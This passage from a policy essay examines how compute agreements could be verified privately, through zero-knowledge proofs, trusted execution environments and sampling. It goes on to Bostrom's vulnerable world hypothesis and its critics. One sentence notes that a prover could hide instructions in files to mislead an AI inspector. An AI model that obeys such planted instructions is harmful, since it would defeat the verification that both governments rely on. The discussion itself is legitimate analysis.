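Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how these proofs work. The prover commits to the weights, then turns the whole computation into equations between whole numbers. The verifier sends random challenges that the prover can answer consistently only if the equations hold. In one common technique, checking a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 short rounds. The verifier's part usually takes a few seconds at most. The prover does far more work than the original computation took, because the proof has to cover every intermediate result.

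Baker and colleagues roughly estimated that the proofs take 500,000 times as much computing as running the model normally. They based this on a test in which one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Such a chip could normally process 668 tokens (word fragments) per second with that model, or about 536,000 tokens in 803 seconds. They counted the proof as covering only one token.

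But the proof covered 2,048 tokens, according to Cankaya and to Xia and colleagues. Dividing by 2,048 reduces the ratio to about 260. That is probably too low, because 668 tokens per second seems to be a speed for generating text, and a chip can read 2,048 tokens at once much faster than it can generate them. At 40 percent of its top speed, an A100 would need about 0.4 seconds for the same pass, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long.

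More recent results are of a similar size. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. They also list a much faster result from a vendor, Attestable, which reports proofs at 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100. The tests used different hardware and levels of security, so the speeds are not directly comparable.

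A thousandfold computing overhead rules out proving a whole frontier training run. If the same ratio applied, a run that took 10,000 chips 290 days would need almost 800 years of proving on the same chips. But a verifier can ask for proofs of random samples. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day with a model of 13 billion weights. The company could prove about 11,000 of its answers each day with 100 of those GPUs, or 0.05 percent of the total. If none of the proofs failed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the answers broke the rules. Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need ten times as many GPUs for the same result.

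That would be a good check on whether the company was secretly running a forbidden model on a large scale, but a poor way to find a few dangerous conversations, since 0.028 percent of 17 billion answers a day is still nearly 5 million. Isolated auditing has the same weakness if it checks equally few samples.

Developers can also use zero-knowledge proofs to answer questions about their training data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes an audit in which the developer runs a test on its own data and releases only the result, with a proof that it ran the test correctly. The developer could show, for instance, that its training data contained no sequences from a list of dangerous viruses. The proof would apply only to the data the developer had committed to, so the verifier would still have to establish that the developer trained the model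 on that data. The paper notes that relatively few publications deal with proofs of training.

Zero-knowledge proofs usually hide the model's weights but reveal its basic structure, such as its number of layers, which companies often keep secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the structure for one older type of AI model. A proof also covers only the computation it describes, so a developer could give a valid proof of one training run while doing another elsewhere. The proofs therefore don't replace chip counts or compute accounting.

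### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that is meant to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. The chip encrypts the data in its memory. When a program starts, the chip calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. A remote user can check the signature to find out which program will handle their data before sending it. This is the attestation described earlier, applied to a whole program.

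These environments slow computing down far less than zero-knowledge proofs do, and companies already use them. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written during a MIRI fellowship, Gloria Z (2026) points out that Apple, Google and WhatsApp have designed private AI services around them. The user's phone checks the attestation and sends an encrypted question that the company should not be able to read.

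Gloria Z suggests that treaty verifiers could build on the same technology. The protected program would also record how much computing it used, run only approved models and apply safety filters. An inspector would study the program once, then confirm by attestation that each chip was running it, without seeing any user's data. A similar check could show that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

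Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments from leading manufacturers. Gloria Z considers most of the weaknesses fixable, but these environments would be much harder to secure under a treaty than in a commercial service. A cloud company mainly has to guard against its own dishonest employees. Under a treaty, the government trying to defeat the protection might own the building and could have years to experiment on identical chips.

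The manufacturers' keys are another obstacle. Whoever controls them could sign false attestations for chips that don't exist. The main key holders, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, are all American, so Beijing would have to believe that Washington had not pressured any of them.

An attestation also covers one program rather than the whole machine. The owner could run an approved program in one protected area and an undeclared one beside it. Gloria Z calculates that a data center with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ undeclared operations in about 100 days by hiding 1 percent of its computing this way. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above that level. An inspector would need power readings, random tests and recomputation to find the hidden 1 percent.

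Trusted execution environments are the most practical method available for a domestic regulator, because the company and the regulator may both be willing to trust Nvidia. For a treaty between the United States and China, Cankaya's design requires less trust, though it needs guarded rooms and much more equipment. Zero-knowledge proofs would be the best replacement for those rooms if the computation they require keeps falling.

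### Two different guarantees

"Privacy-preserving" can mean that the verifier learns little from the system as it works today, or that nobody could later change the system to reveal more. Most of the research concerns the first guarantee, which has exceptions.

Baker and colleagues expect some results to be ambiguous. The verifier could then ask for an explanation, check more samples, request longer answers from the tests and eventually look at the prover's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the data center shut down during the investigation. If hardware faults made one honest record in 10,000 fail its check, an audit of 10,000 records a day would produce about one false alarm a day. The prover might have to disclose something extra to clear up each one. Before anyone relied on the system, the two sides would need to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

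The second guarantee is much harder to provide, as the table shows.

| Design | What protects information today | How it could reveal more later |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and isolated auditing | Only hashes and short verdicts leave the site | New software could search old records for something else |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics hides everything except the statement | A new rule could require proofs of more revealing statements |
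| Trusted execution environments | The chip hides the data from its owner | A new program could disclose more, though its attestation would show that the program had changed |

Short answers offer limited protection if the verifier can keep asking questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one customer among a million. A zero-knowledge proof of each answer would reveal nothing beyond that answer, but the twenty answers together would still identify the customer.

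Cankaya treats the ability to change the questions as an advantage. The verifier could search old records with better software, so a cheater would have to evade methods that nobody had invented yet. This would require the prover to keep its records for a long time. A government that later wanted to know who had asked a chatbot about a banned political party would find the conversations stored in a building with computers designed to search them. Hackers would want the conversations too, as Salt Typhoon wanted the wiretap records.

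The auditing room could run only programs that both the prover and the verifier had signed. Like flexHEG's shared signatures, this would protect each government from the other but would not protect users from the two acting together. Within one country it might help even less, because the government could pass a law requiring the company to sign.

Some protections would be harder to undo. Nobody can reprogram a tap that has no software, although someone could replace it. A cable that carries only a few bits per day can't leak a model, whatever the computers behind it are running. Deleting records after a few days is probably the best protection for users, because no later government could search them. Deletion would also weaken the deterrent Cankaya wants, so the parties would have to choose how much certainty to give up for privacy.

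### Does private monitoring make intrusive monitoring easier?

People may accept monitoring that seems harmless and then find it hard to remove. Installing taps in every large data center would be expensive and controversial, so a promise that nobody will see the data could persuade a legislature to agree. Once the taps were in place, widening the search might take only a software update.

Apple ran into this objection in August 2021, when it announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with fingerprints of known images of child abuse. The cryptography would have kept Apple from learning anything about a user's photos until about 30 of them matched. In response, fourteen security researchers argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that governments could press for the system to look for other material, and that scanning people's own devices was dangerous even if the cryptography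 worked. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

Supporters of private verification reply that without it, governments would choose cruder controls. Gloria Z describes people in AI safety who already want to ban private AI products because they see everyone's loss of privacy as a "freedom tax" that safety requires. Their argument is much weaker if a protected program can apply safety filters without showing anyone the conversation. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that verifying how buyers use exported chips could let the United States replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules.

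Both arguments are reasonable, and which one applies depends on what the private system replaces. Between the United States and China, it would mostly replace spying and guesswork. Neither country is likely to let the other read its AI companies' records, so a private design would make possible inspections that would not otherwise happen. This would increase monitoring, as critics would expect, but it would cover large data centers whose governments had agreed to it.

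Officials can often already demand records within their own country. A law that introduced private checks but left those powers in place would just add a second system. For the new checks to protect anyone, the law would also have to restrict the older, cruder methods.

The risk also depends on what the checks are for. A system that only proves a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations doesn't need to read anyone's conversations, and adapting it to do so would take a lot of new work. Apple's critics would have much more reason to worry about a system built to find forbidden uses of a chatbot, because it has to examine conversations from the start.

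### What has been built and tested

Many of the parts exist, but most were built for other purposes. The table combines accounts from Baker and colleagues, Cankaya, Xia and colleagues, and Gloria Z.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps for stock exchanges, security teams and wiretaps | A commercial tap that hashes AI traffic in a way two rivals could check |
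| Recomputation | Experiments, including exact reproduction of a 4-billion-weight model's results | Proven defenses against forged records of frontier training |
| Isolated auditing | Inspection devices for nuclear warheads that release only a yes or no | A working room with computers from rival governments |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for models with up to 31 billion weights | Affordable proofs of frontier training |
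| Trusted execution environments | Commercial products | Protection that holds against a government that owns the machines |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Long use in other fields | Evidence that they would work against a determined government |

The UK AI Security Institute has tried one of these methods in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy organization OpenMined. It used trusted execution environments to run safety evaluations confidentially. Everyone involved had agreed to cooperate, so the pilot did not test whether the method works against cheating.

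Other work is at an earlier stage. The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating how to tap the fastest connections in AI data centers. It has also begun testing ways to prove that a machine's memory holds no hidden program, by filling the memory with random data and asking for parts of it back. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that used power readings and other telemetry to tell training from inference and estimate a model's size.

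An AI inspector could examine secret files and release only its conclusion. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this was one to four years away. One advantage over a human inspector is that its operators can erase its memory afterward. But the prover might hide instructions in the files to mislead the inspector, and both governments would have to trust the inspector's model.

Funders granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems on their list were getting little or no attention in early 2025. They recommend starting with prototypes and voluntary pilots, then inviting the best available attackers, perhaps including intelligence agencies, to try to break the devices before anyone manufactures millions of them.

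## Could the danger of a technology justify universal surveillance?

Private verification works best when a danger can come only from large data centers and inspectors know what to look for. It would do little against a weapon that anyone could make at home. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what could protect civilization from such an invention, and concludes that a general answer would include watching everyone all the time. His main examples are nuclear and biological weapons, but he also mentions AI.

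### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. If the urn contains a black ball, people will eventually draw it as they keep inventing, and they can't put it back.

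To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy method, such as sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but the secret would leak, or scientists abroad would rediscover it. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. The threat of prison would not deter an attacker who was willing to die. After losing a few cities, governments would turn to paid informants, raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

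The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

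- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

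Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In an interview with Gulan (2026), he said that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization in this way.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

A technology could devastate civilization in several ways, and surveillance of individuals is a good answer to only some of them.

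| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | The glass-and-metal bomb | Yes, and it may be essential |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first wins | Not much, and it could make conflict worse |
| 2b | A great many people have reasons to do something slightly harmful | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Usually not, because governments can punish polluters afterward |
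| 0 | People use a technology without realizing how dangerous it is | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | No, because nobody is hiding anything |

A Type-1 technology can be harder to use than the glass bomb. Bostrom considers a project that takes five semi-skilled people a year. If the project produced one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it produced a deadly enough germ, one successful group could kill billions with a single release.

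Bostrom suggests that the race to build superintelligent AI could be a Type-2a case. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. The danger would come from a few companies or governments with ordinary motives, so monitoring the whole population would not remove it. Those companies and governments would need an agreement and a way to check that all of them were keeping it.

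That is why Bostrom wants stronger global governance as well as better policing. An international institution could forbid states from using a Type-2a technology and inspect them as intrusively as necessary. It could also deal with a state that refused to monitor its citizens for Type-1 threats. Even if such a state refused because it valued privacy, Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. Under the hypothesis, the institution would not have to be democratic, and one dominant superpower could impose the rules on everyone else.

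### Why ordinary policing would not be enough

Bostrom considers two alternatives to policing and global governance. The first, ending all technological development, is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. The second is for governments to slow the most dangerous research and speed up protective work. Bostrom supports this, but it would mostly delay the danger.

The other alternative is to change people's motives so that fewer of them want mass destruction. Bostrom calls those who do the "apocalyptic residual" and estimates that halving their number would reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, and one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. To see why halving that number might help so little, suppose that nobody knows how many successful attackers it would take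 to devastate civilization, except that the number is from 1 to 8,000 and is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Devastation is then certain with 8,000 attackers and still about 92 percent likely with 4,000.

By the same arithmetic, surveillance would have to stop nearly every attacker to make devastation unlikely. If the police stopped 99 of every 100, 80 would still get through, and the chance of devastation would be about 49 percent. To reduce that chance to 20 percent, the police would have to stop all but about six of the 8,000. Bostrom therefore asks for policing so effective that an attack becomes virtually impossible, which no existing state can provide.

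### The high-tech panopticon

To show what this might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". The original panopticon was an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. It works like this:

1. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and audio to the cloud.
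2. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects.
3. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police.

People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. AI programs and human supervisors watch the officers to prevent abuse. Instead of using officers, the system could show an anonymized recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and alert the authorities only if at least ten found it suspicious. In a milder version, only people on a list of possible threats would wear tags. The Orwellian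 names are meant to remind readers how else a government might use the system.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of global economic output if the price fell to around $140 per person per year. That is about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. He thinks the system might save money overall, because it would prevent a lot of ordinary crime.

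A universal surveillance system would take years to build, and a black ball might give very little warning. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it on standby. He acknowledges that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government only has to switch the system on.

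### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom describes the argument as a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He does not judge the overall balance, and he says little about the objections because they are already well known.

He concedes several dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual beliefs or ways of life. People who thought everything they said was on record might become cautious and conventional. If a world government fell into the wrong hands, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Futurism reported that he spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" at the 2019 TED conference.

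Many accounts leave out these qualifications. Futurism's article presents the tags as Bostrom's suggestion. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, lists surveillance among "five specific control mechanisms" that he says Bostrom proposes. But Bostrom dismisses the idea that any of the other four could be a general solution, and he does not decide whether the benefits of surveillance would outweigh its drawbacks.

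The critics have some excuse, because the paper's opening summary says that civilization "would need" real-time worldwide surveillance to have a general defense against black balls that give individuals the power of mass destruction. The summary describes what such a defense would require without advising anyone to build it, but a busy policymaker could easily miss the difference. Ćirković reads Bostrom more carefully in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He criticizes the surveillance proposals but accepts that something like the panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky world.

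### Are there enough attackers to justify watching everyone?

Very few people want to kill millions of others, and those who do are often incompetent. Bostrom mentions that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Neither came close to killing a million people, which shows how difficult mass destruction has been so far. But a Type-1 technology would by definition remove much of that difficulty, so their failure is only modestly reassuring.

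An attacker also needs the skill to use the technology. If one person in a thousand had that skill, and it were unrelated to motive, only eight of the 8,000 people in the example would be able to attack. Eight attackers could not destroy hundreds of cities one at a time, but any one of them could start a pandemic. This is therefore a good objection to universal surveillance as a defense against most weapons, but a much weaker one when the weapon is an engineered germ that spreads by itself.

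Governments could also watch only the people with the relevant skills. Bostrom suggests closer screening of laboratory staff while a technology is still hard to use. In the example, this would cover 8 million people instead of 8 billion. Such screening would stop working once amateurs could use the technology.

The panopticon would make mistakes too. Suppose the AI programs wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day. Officers would have to review 8 million innocent people's recordings daily. If they misjudged only 1 percent of those, the police would make 80,000 unnecessary visits every day, some with weapons. Making the programs less sensitive would reduce the visits but let more attackers through.

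A government that trusted the system might also neglect its other defenses, such as vaccine stockpiles, and would be badly prepared when an attacker got through. Attackers would have a strong reason to apply for jobs as freedom officers. Bostrom's panel of random citizens is a good defense against that, because an attacker could not choose which recordings to judge. The panel would not protect against the people in charge of the whole system.

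### Could the cure be worse?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have committed most of the worst atrocities in history. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's population, and the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's. Tabarrok expects a world government to crush dissent and discourage new technology, because both could threaten its power. It might also develop black-ball weapons to use against rebels.

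Tabarrok adds that a government with the power to solve a problem may not want to solve it. Most governments already have the power to end harmful farm and fossil-fuel subsidies, but the small groups that benefit lobby harder than the many people who pay for them. A world government would attract the same lobbying, with more at stake.

This is a good objection to any argument that assumes a powerful government is safe. It is weaker against Bostrom, because he writes about capacities that several governments might share and limits his case to suppressing acts that nearly everyone opposes. National systems under international inspection would be less dangerous than a single world police force. Tabarrok's prediction that a global state could execute a large share of its dissenters is also speculative, since no such state has existed.

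Bostrom himself has warned that AI surveillance might make a regime "immune to overthrow". In a November 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said that governments could already collect people's calls and messages but could not do much with most of them. AI would let a regime analyze every citizen's political opinions at once. Past tyrannies ended through revolt, defeat in war or quarrels among their leaders. A world regime that could detect every plot and had no foreign enemies might last much longer.

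Bostrom answers that a careful project could reduce the risk of tyranny if it prevented a cruder one. People who build a system in calm times can require several independent groups to approve its use and can limit what each official sees. Those building in the week after a city is destroyed will probably skip both safeguards. The SWIFT searches support this, since they began soon after September 11 and the detailed limits came years later. But safeguards can also fail, as when American spies got into UNSCOM despite its international mandate.

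Surveillance could also create some of the people it was meant to stop. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a scientist who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to destroy civilization, so expanding surveillance and growing extremism could reinforce each other.

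A novel isn't evidence of how common this is. In the example with 8,000 attackers, a system that stopped half of them but doubled their number would achieve nothing. A system that stopped all but one in a thousand would still help even if it doubled the number of attackers, though the doubling would raise the chance of devastation from about 23 percent to 31 percent. The effect matters most for mediocre surveillance, the kind governments are most likely to build.

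Ćirković proposes adding two more modest measures to Bostrom's list. Governments could fund work to turn people away from extremism, and researchers could map the technologies that might come next, to find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. He compares this map to a mechanic's knowledge of a car. A mechanic needs to know how the parts fit together and which ones tend to fail, but not every part in detail.

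The map is worth attempting, but it would have to predict the kind of discoveries that have surprised experts in the past. Publishing it would also be dangerous, because attackers could use a list of the black balls to decide where to look. Bostrom warns that assessing risk can itself increase risk in this way.

### Could better defenses replace surveillance?

Tabarrok's alternative is to invent more things, faster, because dangerous technologies may have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems, for example, could stop an engineered pandemic without anyone watching laboratories. Tabarrok argues that many researchers working at once are more likely to find an antidote before the danger or at the same time. Faster progress would also shorten any period in which people had the dangerous technology but no antidote.

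Suppose that researchers discover a dangerous technology four years before its antidote, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent in each of those years. The total chance is then about 34 percent. If research went twice as fast, the gap would be two years and the chance would fall to 19 percent. But people also have to make the antidote and deliver it to billions of others, while an attacker may need to use the technology only once. If delivery always took three years, the chance of catastrophe would be 52 percent at the original speed and 41 percent at the faster one. Faster research would then reduce the risk by about a fifth, instead of almost half.

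Tabarrok's argument also assumes that every danger has an affordable antidote. That seems more likely for germs than for nuclear explosions, for which he suggests blast-resistant buildings or spreading out the population. Bostrom agrees that protective technology should come first where possible, but acknowledges that destruction may always be easier than defense in some areas. Nobody has enough evidence to settle this, so relying on either defense or surveillance alone is risky.

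Surveillance could also hinder defense. A scientist developing a vaccine handles many of the same materials as someone making a biological weapon, so the panopticon would often flag the people most likely to find an antidote. Tabarrok makes a similar point about enriching uranium with lasers, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. An international ban on the technique would stop law-abiding companies but might not stop North Korea.

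Bostrom replies that if police could reliably stop attacks, governments would not have to ban dangerous fields of research. That is plausible for laboratory biology, where supervisors can approve an experiment in advance, but less convincing for political ideas. Bostrom counts new institutions and ways of cooperating as technologies, and people who feel watched may be slow to propose any that threaten those in power, including some that might offer better ways to live with dangerous technology.

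### A comparison with invented numbers

Someone who accepts both Bostrom's argument and Tabarrok's has to compare the risk of devastation with the risk of tyranny. Suppose that surveillance would reduce the risk of devastation this century from 10 percent to 2 percent but add some risk of tyranny. All the figures here are invented. The table counts each percentage point of devastation risk as one point and weights the risk of tyranny by how bad tyranny would be. A lower total is better, and the total without surveillance is 10.

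| Added risk of tyranny | How bad tyranny is, compared with devastation | Total with surveillance | Does surveillance help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Equally bad | 2 + 5 = 7 | Yes |
| 10% | Equally bad | 2 + 10 = 12 | No |
| 10% | Half as bad | 2 + 5 = 7 | Yes |
| 10% | A quarter as bad, because people could reverse it | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | Yes |
| 5% | Twice as bad, because it would never end | 2 + 10 = 12 | No |

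When the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance helps as long as it adds less than 8 points of tyranny risk. Much therefore depends on how people compare the outcomes. Bostrom told UnHerd that a collapsed civilization might rise again after hundreds or thousands of years, whereas a surveillance dystopia that nobody could overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares most about the distant future might choose the last row, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today might think almost any government was better than 1.2 billion deaths.

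The answer also depends on the size of the danger. If the risk of devastation were 1 percent and surveillance again removed four-fifths of it, that risk would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, while surveillance would still add a 5 percent risk of tyranny. Bostrom says the strength of his argument is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but the risk of tyranny does not shrink with that probability. This is a serious problem for building the system early, when people know least about whether they need it.

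However, a government might build a crude system after the first attack anyway. If the crude system carried a 4 percent risk of tyranny, the total risk without a careful system would be 14 percent, and even a careful system with a 10 percent risk of tyranny would be an improvement, at 12 percent. These totals also leave out the loss of privacy, which is certain. In the first row, surveillance lowers the total by three points, but it would be the worse choice if living under constant observation were as bad as a 4 percent risk of devastation.

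The 8-point reduction is probably the least realistic figure. In the earlier example, a cut that large required stopping all but six of 8,000 attackers. Real surveillance would probably bring a much larger share of the risk of tyranny than of the promised protection.

### Is compute monitoring an alternative to the panopticon?

Compute monitoring is much narrower than the panopticon because it tracks machines rather than people. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about one for every 400 people, and an inspector counting them learns nothing about what anyone does at home. The monitoring also covers only dangers that require a lot of compute, so it would miss the glass bomb, a germ made without AI, and a stolen AI model running on a few chips.

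Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures. In biology, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Suppliers could also check who their customers were. Cloud companies that check large customers would be doing much the same for AI. Bostrom warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

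Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that even this much is possible. He argues that the data and computing power AI needs are easy to get, that people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware, and that no major power will restrict itself while its rivals advance. He also warns that global controls could create worse dangers than the ones they prevent. He prefers constant communication between countries, professional norms and voluntary standards, with stricter rules for a few uses such as autonomous weapons.

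Thierer's comparison with home computing was premature, because frontier training still needs thousands of specialized chips, but he may turn out to be right as compute requirements fall. His doubts about politics have held up better, since the United States and China have not agreed to any limits that inspectors could check. But voluntary standards would be a weak substitute, because the people in the apocalyptic residual would ignore them.

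The best case for compute monitoring as an alternative to universal surveillance starts with nuclear safeguards. Inspectors have tracked uranium and plutonium for decades, and although their powers have grown, they have never needed to watch ordinary households because the material they tracked was hard to make. If AI chips remain as hard to make, counting them could also make it unnecessary to watch households.

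Controlling AI might also prevent some Type-1 dangers, because an advanced AI could teach an amateur to make a terrible weapon. Bostrom told UnHerd that he would like advanced AI to arrive before a revolution in biotechnology, since a safe superintelligence could probably handle the later dangers. If AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology each carried a 10 percent risk, the total risk of facing all three in turn would be about 27 percent. If AI came first and a safe AI then removed the other two risks, the total would be only 10 percent. Compute monitoring could help by giving developers time to make the AI safe.

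Verifying AI agreements could even help prevent a panopticon. A system that interpreted everyone's video in real time would need an enormous number of chips. If each chip could handle 100 people, a figure invented for illustration, the system would need 80 million, about four times Epoch's count. Inspectors with access to the data centers might be able to check that no government was using the chips this way.

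The strongest argument that verifying AI agreements would be a first step toward universal surveillance is that AI chips may not stay scarce. By the time a small business could train a dangerous model, governments would have an inspectorate, a registry and laws allowing searches for forbidden computing. If an attack then happened, they would be more likely to expand those powers than to give them up. MIRI's draft treaty would already monitor AI researchers as well as machines. Bostrom describes how a society could drift toward total transparency through a series of convenient measures until it was only "one more turn of the screw" from the panopticon.

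Compute monitoring could also weaken the principle that governments should not inspect a lawful activity just because someone might misuse it. Governments that accepted such inspections for computing could apply the same reasoning to biology, chemistry or encrypted messages. Each extension might look reasonable on its own, especially if the monitoring system were designed to hide most of the data from inspectors.

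Both cases are plausible, but they fit different kinds of monitoring. A software update could not turn a chip registry into a network of freedom tags. A government that wanted to watch everyone could do it sooner with telephones and street cameras, which already record people and their movements. The main exception is monitoring what people ask AI systems. Bostrom's warning about a regime that knows every citizen's opinions assumes access to citizens' communications, and a verifier that searched chatbot conversations for forbidden uses would already have some of those communications.
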